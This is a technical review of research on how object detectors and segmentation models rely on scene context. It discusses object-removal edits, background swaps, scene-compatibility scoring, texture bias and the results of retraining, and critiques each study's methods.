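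Nine of the 15 context-dependent classes listed for Faster R-CNN are also among the 16 listed for YOLOv2, but kites are not. Nemes and Jordan conclude that the dependence comes from the dataset rather than the type of detector.

The experiment has no control for the effect of the grey paint. People are common in COCO and often large, so hiding them covers more of the image than hiding skateboards does. Hiding a snowboarder also puts a large grey shape right against the snowboard that the detector is supposed to find. Painting an equal area of snow grey would show how much of the loss comes from the missing person.

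Some of the figures also rest on little data. YOLOv2 kept exactly 80.0% of its AP for hair driers whether the researchers hid televisions, sinks or bottles, which suggests that the score depends on a handful of detections.

Hiding context sometimes raised accuracy. With laptops hidden, YOLOv2's AP for keyboards rose to 109.4% of its original value. Nemes and Jordan think the detector could not reliably tell whether a laptop's keys counted as a separate keyboard, probably because the human labels were inconsistent. If so, hiding the laptops raised precision by removing false detections. For example, if a detector reports ten keyboards, of which eight are real and two are parts of laptops, hiding the laptops raises precision from 80% to 100%, even though the detector finds no more keyboards than before.

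### What different fills leave behind

A grey mask hides an object's colour and texture but leaves its outline, size and position. For some classes, the outline is of little use to the detector. Faster R-CNN kept 0.0% of its AP for masked zebras and 1.5% for masked trains, but 57.5% for stop signs and 75.4% for surfboards. Masking snowboards changed their AP by at most 8.6%, because it is not among the three largest changes that the table lists for the class, the third of which was a fall to 91.4%.

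Nemes and Jordan take such cases as a sign that the surroundings hold more information than the object's own pixels. A simpler explanation is that a flat grey board still looks like a snowboard. For objects like these, a grey mask is closer to an appearance edit than a removal.

Blurred fills make the patch less conspicuous. *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) uses 13 removal edits. Nine fill the object with a plain colour and soften its border with a median filter. Two use the mean or median colour of the pixels between the object's outline and its box, and two use standard tools that extend the surrounding colours into the gap. All 13 can leave a smooth patch, without natural texture, in roughly the shape of the object. Blurring the object's own pixels instead would preserve more of the object, including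 its main colours and coarse shape.

A blank fill also adds information. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) studies image retrieval, in which a network turns each picture into a list of numbers and finds pictures with similar lists. Blanking out everything except the object caused the network to mix the blank area into the object's features, and failed searches matched pictures of plain backgrounds. The effect was much stronger for small objects. The study's overall measure of reliance on context hardly depended on the fill, though, so the choice of fill may matter less for ranking models than for interpreting a single failure.

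Generative inpainting replaces an object with a guess at the background behind it. When this works, no silhouette remains. *CrimEdit* (2025) reports that simple inpainting models often paint an unwanted random object inside the mask, while newer ones, trained on pairs of images with and without an object, can also erase the object's visual effects within the masked area. If a detector still reports a chair after a chair has been removed this way, it may be right, because the inpainting model may have painted a new one.

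Traces can also remain outside the mask. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), the red glare of a taillight sometimes stayed on the road after the editor erased the car. The researchers excluded scenes where the object remained visible, other evidence still identified it, or the edit left a large artefact. Without such checks, a tester could mistake a correct response to the glare for a false detection of the erased car.

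### Does the model still report the missing object?

Tian and colleagues wanted to know whether a detection rests on the object or on its surroundings. They used two metamorphic relations:

- If the object stays and everything else changes, the detection should stay similar.
- If the object goes and everything else stays, the detection should change.

To test the first relation, they pasted or blended the object onto one of 12 new backgrounds, or painted its original background grey. With the 13 removals, this gave 38 edits.

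Comparing detections before and after an edit requires matching them. For each original detection, the researchers found the labelled object of the same class with the highest IoU. After the edit, they took whichever new detection overlapped that object most. Let *I* be the IoU between the labelled object and the original detection, and *I′* its IoU with the new one. The scores are

- object kept: 1 − max(0, *I* − *I′*) / *I* if the label is unchanged, and 0 otherwise;
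- object removed: max(0, *I* − *I′*) / *I*.

They averaged each score over the edits, giving every type of edit equal weight, and then took the mean of the two averages. If the result was 0.5 or less, they considered the detection to be based largely on irrelevant features.

The removal score ignores the label, which can make a correct response look like a failure. Suppose a dog is in front of a sofa, and a detector finds the dog with an IoU of 0.8. After an editor removes the dog, the detector reports only the sofa, whose box has an IoU of 0.6 with the dog's old position. The removal score is (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.25, almost as low as if the detector were still reporting the dog.

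The researchers tested ten detectors, four on COCO and six on PASCAL VOC. The table shows the share of well-placed detections (IoU of at least 0.5) that had low scores. Backbones are in brackets where specified.

| Detector | COCO | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 27.0% | 28.3% |
| SSD (ResNet-50) | 21.2% | 16.7% |
| SSD (VGG-16) | – | 14.4% |
| SSD (MobileNet) | – | 21.5% |
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53) | 15.1% | 8.5% |
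| YOLOv3 (MobileNet) | 29.1% | 17.4% |

Tian and colleagues say that the share is around 10% to 20% for most models, but it is above 20% for five of the ten. Switching YOLOv3 from Darknet-53 to the less accurate MobileNet roughly doubled the share on both datasets. The figure for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC comes from only 918 detections, compared with more than 8,000 for each of the other detectors on that dataset.

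Because the final score averages both relations, it doesn't show whether a detector kept reporting a missing object or lost a visible one on a strange background. The researchers asked five students to judge whether low-scoring results were problematic, but only for an image classifier. The shares in the table are therefore better for comparing detectors than for estimating how many detections are unsound.

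More recent studies directly test whether a model will report that an object is missing. In *CFCamo*, Li, Yoshie and Ieiri (2026) studied models that search for camouflaged animals and other hidden objects. Every image in the standard tests for this task contains a target, so the tests don't penalize a model that always reports one. The researchers erased the target from 2,352 test images with the inpainter ObjectClear. They then gave Seg-R1-7B, a vision-language model, the option of answering that nothing was there. It still drew a box on 38% of the edited images in the largest set.

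A model trained only on images with targets gave the "nothing there" answer on 1.4% to 5.2% of the edited images, depending on the dataset. A copy trained on both original and edited images did so on 92% to 97%. The two models scored almost the same on the standard test, so that test did not reveal the problem.

However, the researchers used ObjectClear for both the training and the test images, so the second model may have partly learned to recognize the inpainter's traces. A sham edit that inpaints an empty patch of background and leaves the animal in place would test this.

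*Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning* (Li, Juvekar and colleagues, 2025) replaces the target object instead of leaving a gap. Its benchmark, HalluSegBench, has 3,673 pairs of images in which, for example, a yellow taxi replaces a blue bus. The researchers prompted text-guided segmentation models to segment the missing bus and measured how much of the taxi they masked, with a smaller penalty for masks elsewhere. A mask that covers exactly the taxi scores 1, and an empty mask scores 0.

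For the model LISA-7B, this score averaged 0.73 on prompts that describe an object directly. It was 0.31 when the researchers used the original photographs and asked for the replacement object, such as a taxi where there was only a bus. Eight of the nine models did worse on the edited images, and the researchers conclude that segmenters rely on context more than on what is visible. The comparison doesn't fully isolate context, because a generated taxi may be harder to recognize than a photographed bus.

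### How removal changes the labels of everything else

In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) studied how removing objects affects semantic segmentation. They used the UperNet segmenter and ADE20K, a dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes with 140 labelled classes. To remove an object, they slightly enlarged its labelled mask and filled the area with an inpainting network. They removed only objects that covered less than 30% of the image, and excluded large background classes such as sky and road, because the inpainter could not fill such large gaps convincingly.

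They then compared the IoU of every other class before and after the removal, using only the pixels outside the removed region. They excluded that region because the original labels still mark it as "car" where the inpainter has painted road, so a correct prediction of "road" would count as an error. For each pair of classes, they recorded how often removing one changed the IoU of the other by more than a fixed amount.

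Removing cars affected the segmentation of road in 21% of cases and of sidewalk in 22%. In one image, the model labelled part of the road as sidewalk after the car was removed. Removing trees affected the labels for grass, and removing a street sign affected the labels for both road and sidewalk, sometimes far from the edit.

Shetty and colleagues give two reasons to think that the missing objects caused these changes. First, most pairs of classes showed little or no effect, whereas a general reaction to inpainting would have affected many pairs. Second, as a control, they flipped the mask horizontally, so that the inpainter filled an area of the same size and shape elsewhere and left the car in place. The output hardly changed in the examples they show, but there are only a few, and the flipped mask may have fallen on areas that were easier to fill.

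Some removals improved segmentation of the remaining objects. Removing lamps made ceiling lights easier to segment, and removing armchairs did the same for chairs and sofas. As with keyboards and laptops, the model had been confusing the removed class with a similar one.

The researchers also trained UperNet on images with objects removed. The best version penalized the model for predicting the removed object's label in the filled area, and removed easy classes more often so that the model trained more on the hard ones. The share of affected cases fell from 21% to 9% for road and from 22% to 14% for sidewalk. Overall mIoU rose slightly, from 0.377 to 0.385. The table shows IoU on unedited photographs, 258 with cars and 149 without.

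| Training | Road, with cars | Road, without cars | Sidewalk, with cars | Sidewalk, without cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| With removals | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The gain on photographs without cars is the best evidence that the method works, because editing artefacts cannot have influenced it. Both models did much worse when cars were absent, but those photographs may be harder for other reasons.

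The choice of objects to remove during training mattered much more than the quality of the fill. Removing objects completely at random lowered mIoU to 0.320, because it often erased large things such as beds and mountains. With one version of the training, leaving the gaps empty gave an mIoU of 0.375, compared with 0.379 when the inpainter filled them.

Splitting photographs into those with and without cars resembles a method that needs no editing. In *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection*, Vonder Haar, Elvira and colleagues (2024) trained a YOLOv8 detector on photographs of emergency vehicles. They tested it on four sets of 43 photographs, and chose three of the sets for what else the photographs showed.

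| Test set | Vehicles correctly detected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | 34 of 54 | 63.0% |
| People in every image | 25 of 45 | 55.6% |
| Buildings in every image | 40 of 48 | 83.3% |
| People and buildings in every image | 38 of 58 | 65.5% |

The researchers conclude that buildings help the detector considerably, but each set contains different vehicles, and those photographed near buildings may appear larger or less obstructed. The set with both people and buildings did little better than the ordinary mix, so either people cancelled out the benefit or the building photographs were easier for some other reason. Erasing the buildings from those 43 photographs and running the detector again would help decide between these explanations.

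### When reliance on context is an error

Researchers disagree about whether a model should use context. In *Context in object detection*, a review of more than 265 publications, Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues (2025) argue that context makes detectors more accurate. For example, a keyboard in a blurry photograph is hard to identify in isolation but easy when it sits on a desk in front of a monitor. People also use context this way, and it helps most when an object is small, blurred or partly hidden.

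Probability theory supports this view. An ideal observer choosing between two labels would multiply how many times better one label fits the object's pixels by how many times more common it is in such a scene. If a blurry shape beside a monitor looks equally like a keyboard and a tray, but keyboards are 20 times as common there, the odds are 20 to 1 for a keyboard. If a sharper photograph fits a tray 1,000 times better, the odds become 50 to 1 for a tray. Context should therefore matter a great deal for unclear objects and very little for clear ones.

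The grey masks produced roughly this pattern. Hiding people barely affected the detection of bears and buses but greatly affected the detection of toothbrushes and snowboards. Detectors also seem to use an object's surroundings often. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) looked for pixels sufficient to produce a detection. At least some of these pixels lay outside the predicted box for 62% of YOLO's detections, 63% of the transformer RT-DETR's and 75% of Faster R-CNN's. These figures count a pixel just outside the box the same as a distant one, so they don't show how far the dependence reaches.

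The opposing view is that models use context even when the object is clear, and that the patterns they learned may not hold in other data. Zlotnikov and colleagues point out that a pattern can predict the right label in the training data without being causally connected to what the object is. Jamali and colleagues themselves list objects in unusual places as an unsolved problem for detectors.

An image classifier tested by Shetty and colleagues relied heavily on other objects to recognize computer mice. Its AP for mice was 0.88, but in 95% of the images with a mouse, erasing some other object left a lower "mouse" score than erasing the mouse itself.

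Shetty and colleagues accept some dependence on context. Removing a plant changed the segmentation of its pot in 50% of cases, often because the model relabelled the pot as a trash can. They call this reasonable and harmless, since an empty pot does look like a trash can. Using cars to tell road from sidewalk is a fault, because a road without cars is still a road, and a self-driving car that confuses road and sidewalk could cause an accident.

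On ADE20K, training on images with objects removed reduced the model's reliance on context without lowering overall accuracy, which suggests that much of that reliance wasn't useful. In a smaller experiment with only cars, roads and sidewalks, the same approach lowered mIoU from 0.774 to 0.742 when the researchers trained on all the images. Vonder Haar and colleagues only want to make developers aware of reliance on context, not to reduce it.

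Once an object has been completely removed, detecting it is an error, even if the surroundings make its presence likely. Detections are harder to judge when the object is present but hidden. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) tested three models on piles of objects in which other items covered the target. Grounding DINO's confidence had no correlation with how much of the target was visible, while the correlations were 0.45 for OWLv2 and 0.25 for SAM 3. Under heavy occlusion, almost none of the three models' confident detections landed on the target. Grounding DINO tended to draw its box around the whole pile. It may be right that the target is in the pile, but a robot that has to pick up the target also needs to know where it is.

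## Moving an object or replacing its background

An edit can move an object or replace its background without removing the object. The object is still in the picture, so a detector that stops detecting it has made an error. ContextShift, the benchmark by Zlotnikov and colleagues, tests five detectors this way: the two-stage Faster R-CNN, the one-stage YOLO26M, and three transformer detectors (Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE).

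### How ContextShift edits an image

The benchmark starts from 4,952 COCO images. Some edits rotate, shrink, enlarge or move one object, and the inpainting network LaMa fills any gap the object leaves. Others keep every labelled object in place and replace the rest of the picture with a plain colour, a smooth gradient or blurry noise. The published set has 131,885 images, of which 107,764 are edited and 24,121 are unedited copies for comparison.

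The program adds the natural backgrounds, which aren't part of the set, during testing. It pastes each object onto 30 photographs from Places365, a collection of about 1.8 million images sorted into 365 kinds of scene. To hide the join, it trims and softens the object's border, shifts the object's brightness by up to 15% towards the new background, and blurs it very slightly. These edits slightly change the object's appearance.

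To summarize the effect of an edit across several strengths, the researchers plot AP at an IoU of 0.5 against edit strength and measure the area under the curve. They divide this by the area the curve would have if AP had stayed at its value on unedited images. A relative area of 1 means AP did not fall on average, and 0.5 means it fell by half on average.

### Rotating, resizing and moving one object

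The table shows averages over the five detectors, scored only on the edited object. Ranges across the detectors are in brackets.

| Edit | Seed images | Relative AP area | Change in missed objects | Change in false detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating | 1,582 | 0.57 | +93% (62 to 147) | +6% |
| Shrinking | 4,952 | 0.81 | +106% (41 to 168) | −18% |
| Moving | 1,355 | 0.94 | +16% (−0.2 to 41) | −20% |
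| Enlarging | 1,376 | 1.05 | −8% (−12 to −5) | +5% |

The paper's summary reports a mean change of −16.4% in missed objects after objects are moved, which is outside the range it states. The individual detectors' results average +16.4%, so the minus sign must be a misprint.

Of these four edits, only moving comes close to changing an object's context alone. Shrinking an object also removes pixels. If an unusual size for the scene were the main problem, enlarging objects should also make them harder to detect, but the detectors found enlarged objects slightly more often than the originals. The simplest explanation is that bigger objects are easier to detect.

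Shrinking an object may also change which features a detector can use. In *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors*, Cao and Johnson (2021) adjusted the pixels of artificial images until a detector found chosen objects in them. Small objects in these images had clear outlines and depended on their surroundings, while large ones were jumbles of parts and textures. This suggests that a shrunken bus loses the windows and wheels that helped identify it, and that the detector relies more on its surroundings.

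Rotation changes the object's own features, because a bus on its side has vertical edges where an upright bus has horizontal ones. AP fell sharply at 45 and 90 degrees but partly recovered at 180. An upside-down bus keeps its horizontal edges and the proportions of its box, but it is at least as strange in a street as a bus on its side, so strangeness in the scene can't explain the recovery.

Moving an object without changing its pixels or size did little harm to detection. YOLO26M missed nearly the same number of objects as before, while Faster R-CNN missed 41% more. Because the object stays in the same scene, this edit tests the effect of its position and immediate surroundings rather than the setting as a whole.

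These figures come from different sets of objects, so ranking the edits by them is unreliable. The benchmark rotates an object only if its box covers less than a quarter of the image, and moves one only if there is room, but it shrinks objects in all 4,952 images.

### Scoring how well an object fits a scene

To vary the setting systematically, the researchers needed a measure of how well each object class goes with each kind of scene. They used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance. For an object class *o* and a scene type *p*,

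NPMI(*o*, *p*) = log₂[*P*(*o*, *p*) / (*P*(*o*) *P*(*p*))] / (−log₂ *P*(*o*, *p*)),

where *P*(*o*) and *P*(*p*) are the shares of images with the object and with the scene type, and *P*(*o*, *p*) is the share with both.

Suppose an object appears in 10% of all images, a scene type makes up 20%, and 5% of images have both. If the two were independent, 2% would have both. The ratio is 0.05 / 0.02 = 2.5, whose base-2 logarithm is 1.32. Dividing by −log₂ 0.05 = 4.32 gives an NPMI of about 0.31.

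The score is 0 if the object and the scene are unrelated, 1 if they only occur together, and −1 if they never occur together. Pizza scores 0.87 with pizzerias, about 0 with pub interiors, and −0.18 with Zen gardens.

The researchers got the counts by running the YOLO-World detector on Places365. This is slightly circular, because a detector that relies on context might report a pizza in a pizzeria when there isn't one. When they recomputed the scores with each of the five tested detectors, the correlations with the original scores were between 0.68 and 0.78. The scores therefore don't just reflect a quirk of YOLO-World, but they could still reflect a bias that all the detectors share.

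### More missed objects, but fewer false detections

Natural backgrounds had the largest effect. On images with a single object, the number of missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector, while false detections fell by 33% to 61%. Zlotnikov and colleagues call this pattern prediction suppression, since the detectors mostly produced fewer detections rather than more incorrect ones.

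On images with several objects, where the researchers scored one object chosen at random, misses rose by only between 24% and 72%. The other objects may have provided helpful context. The percentages may also be smaller because the detectors missed more objects to begin with. For example, going from 5 misses per 100 objects to 10 is a 100% increase, but going from 20 to 25 is an increase of only 25%.

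Plain backgrounds did much less harm. Averaged over the five detectors, misses rose by 13% with a solid colour, 20% with a gradient and 32% with blurry noise. With a solid colour, YOLO26M missed slightly fewer objects than in the original photographs. False detections fell by 37% to 52%, but this is weak evidence of suppression because an empty background contains little that a detector could mistake for an object.

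AP can hide this pattern because it also rises when a detector makes fewer false detections. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 objects and makes 30 false detections. Its recall is 0.90 and its precision is 90/120 = 0.75. If the false detections are spread evenly over the confidence ranking, precision is the same at every level of recall, and AP is roughly 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.68. After an edit, the detector finds 80 objects and makes 12 false detections. Recall falls to 0.80 and precision rises to 0.87, so AP rises to about 0.70 even though the detector misses twice as many objects.

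The measured cases are less extreme. On images with several objects and natural backgrounds, YOLO26M kept 92% of its AP but missed 24% more objects. The five detectors each lost between 49.6% and 50.8% of their mAP on COCO-O, but the largest increase in missed objects on ContextShift was three times the smallest.

AP also understates the effect of an edit when computed over every object in the image. The relative AP area was between 0.51 and 0.62 for the rotated objects alone, but at least 0.92 for all objects in the same images.

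### Missing candidates or lower confidence?

A detector could miss an object on a new background because it places a suitable box but scores it below the threshold of 0.25, or because it does not place a suitable box at all. Lowering the threshold fixes only the first problem.

Zlotnikov and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.01, which recovered some of the missed objects but left a substantial gap. They then counted the objects for which the detector produced a candidate, meaning at least one box with an IoU of at least 0.5 and a score of at least 0.01. For objects with a candidate both before and after the edit, they also compared the highest scores. The table groups the results into fifths by NPMI.

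| NPMI of object and new background | Objects with a candidate | Confidence where a candidate remains |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

They conclude that an unfamiliar background mainly prevents candidates from forming. The scores support this, since they dropped straight to zero for objects that lost their candidate, with few intermediate values.

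However, the comparison of scores is biased towards that conclusion because it leaves out every object whose confidence collapsed. If a background lowers one box's score from 0.80 to 0.005, the test records a lost candidate and no change in confidence. The test shows only that the loss is all-or-nothing for individual objects. To find out whether a box never formed or formed and then received a tiny score, a tester would have to inspect the region proposals of Faster R-CNN or the object slots of a transformer.

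The explanation also fits some edits better than others. With a solid colour, the share of objects with a candidate fell by 2.8% and confidence fell by 3.0%. With blurry noise, they fell by 8.4% and 6.3%, respectively. In both cases, lower confidence is about as important as missing candidates.

In *Exploring the Bounds of the Utility of Context for Object Detection*, Barnea and Ben-Shahar (2017) calculated how much a detector's AP could rise if an ideal rule combined its confidence scores with facts about the scene, such as whether there is a person nearby. They grouped detections by confidence and context, then ranked the groups by their ratio of true to false detections. AP could rise a lot for some classes but hardly at all for others, partly because context doesn't help distinguish well-placed boxes from badly placed ones. The rule only reorders boxes that the detector has already produced,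 so it can't recover an object that has no box. If context does affect which candidates form, this method misses that part of its influence.

### Are moderately typical scenes the easiest?

As the table shows, the detectors lost the fewest candidates on backgrounds with an NPMI slightly below zero, and more at higher or lower values. AP followed the same pattern. This is surprising because one would expect the backgrounds that best match the object to be the easiest.

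Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn to recognize an object in a familiar setting only within a narrow range of sizes, positions and lighting. A car pasted onto a highway often falls outside that range. The detector has learned no such limits for a car in an unrelated scene.

They also checked the pattern on unedited photographs. A classifier assigned a scene type to each COCO image, and the researchers sorted 36,335 objects into five equal groups by NPMI. Detection was again best in the middle group. Compared with that group, the least compatible group had 23% to 35% lower AP and 29% to 66% more misses, and the most compatible group had 6% to 14% lower AP and 8% to 23% more misses.

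This shows that pasting didn't create the whole pattern. It also undermines the explanation, because objects in unedited photographs already have the right lighting, size and position, and such mismatches can't account for their lower AP in highly compatible scenes. The comparison also doesn't hold the objects constant. Books in a library or cars on a highway tend to be small, numerous and partly hidden, which would make them harder to detect in any setting.

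Crowding might also explain the results for the pasted images. A photograph of a highway probably already contains cars, which could overlap the pasted one or compete with it for detections. Repeating the test with only backgrounds that contain no object of the same class would show whether this matters.

A new background may also cause a detector to miss an object by camouflaging it. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) placed 44 seals in 15 new environments each and ran a seal detector on the 660 images. The detector missed only 42 seals (6.4%). Of these, 14 were on beaches, 8 in rocky places and 7 in winter scenes, while virtually none were in offices, cities or deserts. Beaches, rocky places and winter scenes are some of the most natural settings for a seal, but their sand, rock or snow can hide it. The detector also mistook clouds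 and studio equipment for seals, so new backgrounds don't always reduce false detections.

The peak also depends on how one measures compatibility. Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated the test, measuring compatibility simply by how often objects and scenes occur together in COCO's captions. AP rose steeply at first and then levelled off, with no decline for the most common pairs. With this measure, three of the five detectors missed 2% to 15% fewer objects on the new backgrounds than on the originals, so the claim that suppression doesn't depend on the measure is too strong.

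As a control, they also chose backgrounds by how similar the words for object and scene are in spelling, which is unrelated to what the pictures show. The curves were flat, as expected, but the detectors still missed 40% to 126% more objects. Much of the damage therefore comes from replacing the background at all, whatever the scene. An especially good or bad match has an additional effect.

The group with the highest NPMI also covers a wide range, from 0.04, barely above chance, to 0.74, so its average is weak evidence about the most typical scenes. The harm from badly matched backgrounds is well supported because it appears in both pasted and unedited images. Well-matched backgrounds cause a smaller drop, which has several possible explanations.

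### Other tests of the background

Kayhan and van Gemert (2022), in *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors*, built a toy problem with fully controlled context. The top-left quarter of each image showed a pullover or a shirt, and the other three quarters showed other clothes, shoes or bags. Three small networks had to tell the pullovers from the shirts. The first saw only the object, the second processed the whole image and then cropped the object's features, like Faster R-CNN, and the third used the whole image throughout, like YOLO.

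| Context | Object only | Features cropped | Whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 87.9% | 88.1% | 86.9% |
| Unrelated to the object | 87.9% | 86.7% | 83.7% |
| Usually matches the object | 87.9% | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| Always matches the object | 87.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Always matched in training, swapped in the test | 87.9% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

Unrelated context was slightly worse than no context, which agrees with ContextShift's finding that plain-colour backgrounds do less harm than real scenes. When context had been perfectly reliable in training, the networks relied on it and ignored the object almost entirely. Context in real photographs is never that reliable, so the last row shows how the failure works but not how severe it is in practice.

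Kayhan and van Gemert then blacked out everything around objects in COCO images and uncovered it step by step. Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 classified objects best, at 90.2% and 87%, with 100 pixels of surroundings visible on each side. For about three quarters of the classes, results were better with some of the context than with all of it. With no context, Faster R-CNN's result for bottles fell by 61%, while YOLOv3 did slightly better on cats, beds and giraffes. The loss for bottles is not directly comparable to the much milder effect of ContextShift's plain-colour backgrounds, because the black mask also hides the other labelled objects, which ContextShift keeps.

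Results differ for generated backgrounds. *ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) used a diffusion model to repaint the backgrounds of 1,127 COCO images. Some prompts were captions of the original image, so the new background should roughly match the old one. Others specified a colourful or textured background. The table shows results for two detectors and the average for seven image classifiers, which had to name the largest object.

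| Background | DETR, AP | DETR, recall | Mask R-CNN, mask AP | Classifiers, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 87.2% |
| From a caption of the original | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 85.7% |
| Coloured | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 66.7% |
| Textured | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 64.0% |

DETR's AP fell by 18% to 20% but its recall fell by only 6% to 12%, so it must have made more false detections, ranked them higher or placed its boxes less accurately. In ContextShift, by contrast, AP tended to understate the number of newly missed objects.

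The caption row is the most informative because it comes close to a sham edit. A background that roughly matched the original lowered the detectors' AP about as much as a coloured or textured one, so most of their loss can't come from an unfamiliar setting. The main object was still recognizable, since the classifiers lost only 1.5 points. One possible cause is that the diffusion model painted extra objects into the background. If a detector correctly reports an unlabelled chair, that counts as a false detection, but the chair doesn't affect the score of a classifier that names only the largest object.

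### What training on edited images changed

If detectors miss objects because they have learned to expect certain surroundings, training on mismatched images should help. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained versions of YOLO26M on COCO's 118,000 training images plus about 11,000 edited ones, with a different kind of edit for each version. They tested these versions on 990 images not used in training.

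Every version did better than the baseline on unedited photographs. Missed objects fell from 0.123 per image to between 0.096 and 0.112, and AP rose from 0.877 to between 0.888 and 0.904. AP and misses per image add up to exactly 1 for every version, so both figures reflect the same improvement. The "AP" in this test seems to be the share of objects found, with one object scored per image.

The retrained models also made 22% to 36% more predictions. The version trained on swapped backgrounds made 36% more, or at least 0.3 extra predictions per image, but missed only 0.022 fewer objects per image. More than nine in ten of the extra predictions must therefore be duplicates, false detections or real objects that the test didn't score. The researchers don't report false detections alongside these gains, so the retrained models may simply predict more of everything.

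For rotation, shrinking and background swaps, the model trained on an edit did best on images with that edit. Training on rotated objects raised the relative AP area for rotation from 0.59 to 0.82, and training on shrunken objects raised the area for shrinking from 0.82 to 0.94. Swapped backgrounds remained difficult even after training on them, which raised the area only from 0.35 to 0.39. But training on enlarged objects lowered the area for enlarging from 1.10 to 1.07, and the model trained on rotated objects did best on moved ones.

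Training on swapped backgrounds raised the average score on the other four edits by less than one percentage point, from 0.872 for the baseline to 0.879. The researchers report that this training also carried over best to other edits, with a gain of 11.3 points, but their baseline average includes swapped backgrounds, by far the hardest test, while the retrained model's average leaves them out.

The experiment also lacks a version trained on 11,000 extra unedited images. Zlotnikov and colleagues argue that repeating images tends to make detectors worse, so any gain must come from the edits. Their argument is plausible, but training on the unedited images would have tested it directly.

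Earlier work offers evidence both for and against training detectors to rely less on context. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) designed patches that make YOLO miss every object of a chosen class without touching any of them, and found that limiting the detector's use of context during training gave some protection. *On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding* (2018) uses a model of context to paste extra objects into training images where they fit, and reports that this improves detection and segmentation.

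## Changing colour, texture or material while keeping the shape

An appearance-level edit changes an object's surface, whereas replacing the background leaves the object's pixels unchanged. Painting a red bus green changes only its colour. Covering it in a brick pattern changes its texture, meaning the fine pattern of light and dark on its surface, and usually its colour too. Turning it into a wooden bus changes its material, which affects its colour, texture and how it reflects light. Many experiments change two or three of these properties at once, which makes it harder to tell which one caused a result.

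### Texture bias in image classifiers

Much of the interest in texture comes from an experiment on image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. They showed 1,280 of these images to people and to four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 17% to 43% for the classifiers.

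This may not hold for detectors and segmenters. A classifier may be able to label a whole picture from a patch of fur, but a detector also has to find where the animal ends, and a segmenter has to trace its outline. Their training therefore rewards the use of shape more directly than a classifier's does. A segmenter could also use edges to find the border and texture to label the interior.

In one experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained one classifier on ordinary photographs and others partly or wholly on photographs repainted in the style of random paintings, then used each as the backbone of a Faster R-CNN detector. Training the backbone on both kinds of image, with a final round on ordinary photographs, raised the detector's mAP on PASCAL VOC from 70.7 to 75.1. The researchers suggest that shape-based features suit detection because bounding boxes follow an object's overall shape.

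However, a stronger preference for shape was not enough to improve detection. The classifier trained only on repainted photographs chose the shape 81% of the time, up from 22%, but the detector built on it scored 70.6, no better than the standard one. That classifier was also much less accurate on ordinary photographs, which may have cancelled out any benefit from its preference for shape.

### New textures on the same objects

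In *Trapped in texture bias*, Theodoridis, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested instance segmentation models on COCO validation images repainted in the style of randomly chosen paintings. They made three versions of each image, applying the new style to the whole image, only the labelled objects, or only the background. Repainting the whole image can make an object's border disappear, but the other two versions preserve it.

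The style transfer works on feature maps. An encoder *f* turns the photograph *c* and the painting *s* into features, a step called AdaIN gives the photograph's features the same averages and spread as the painting's, and a decoder *g* turns the result back into an image:

*t* = *g*((1 − α) *f*(*c*) + α AdaIN(*f*(*c*), *f*(*s*))).

The strength α runs from 0 to 1. Setting α = 0 gives a sham edit, in which the painting has no influence but the encoder and decoder still slightly alter the image's textures and shapes.

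The researchers ran 68 models on the original image set and 60 edited copies of it. The table shows how much of their original AP the models kept on the edited copies, averaged within each group of similar models.

| Area edited | Objects scored | AP kept at α = 0 | AP kept at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | All | 58% | 18% |
| Whole image | Small | 19% | 4% |
| Whole image | Large | 78% | 28% |
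| Objects only | All | 72% | 47% |
| Objects only | Large | 87% | 56% |
| Background only | Small | 63% | 63% |
| Background only | Large | 96% | 101% |

About half of the overall loss comes from the processing alone. The drop on fully repainted images is 82%, but 42 points of it are already present at α = 0, before any new texture is added. The effect of texture is clearer on large objects. When only the objects were repainted, the models kept 87% of their AP on large objects after the sham edit and 56% after the full one, so the new surface itself reduced AP considerably.

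When the background was repainted, AP for small objects fell to 63% at α = 0 and stayed there at α = 1. Theodoridis and colleagues take this as evidence that models need context to segment small objects. The models clearly react to pixels outside the object, but a completely new background texture did not lower AP further, so the drop seems to come from lost fine detail or from the join around the object.

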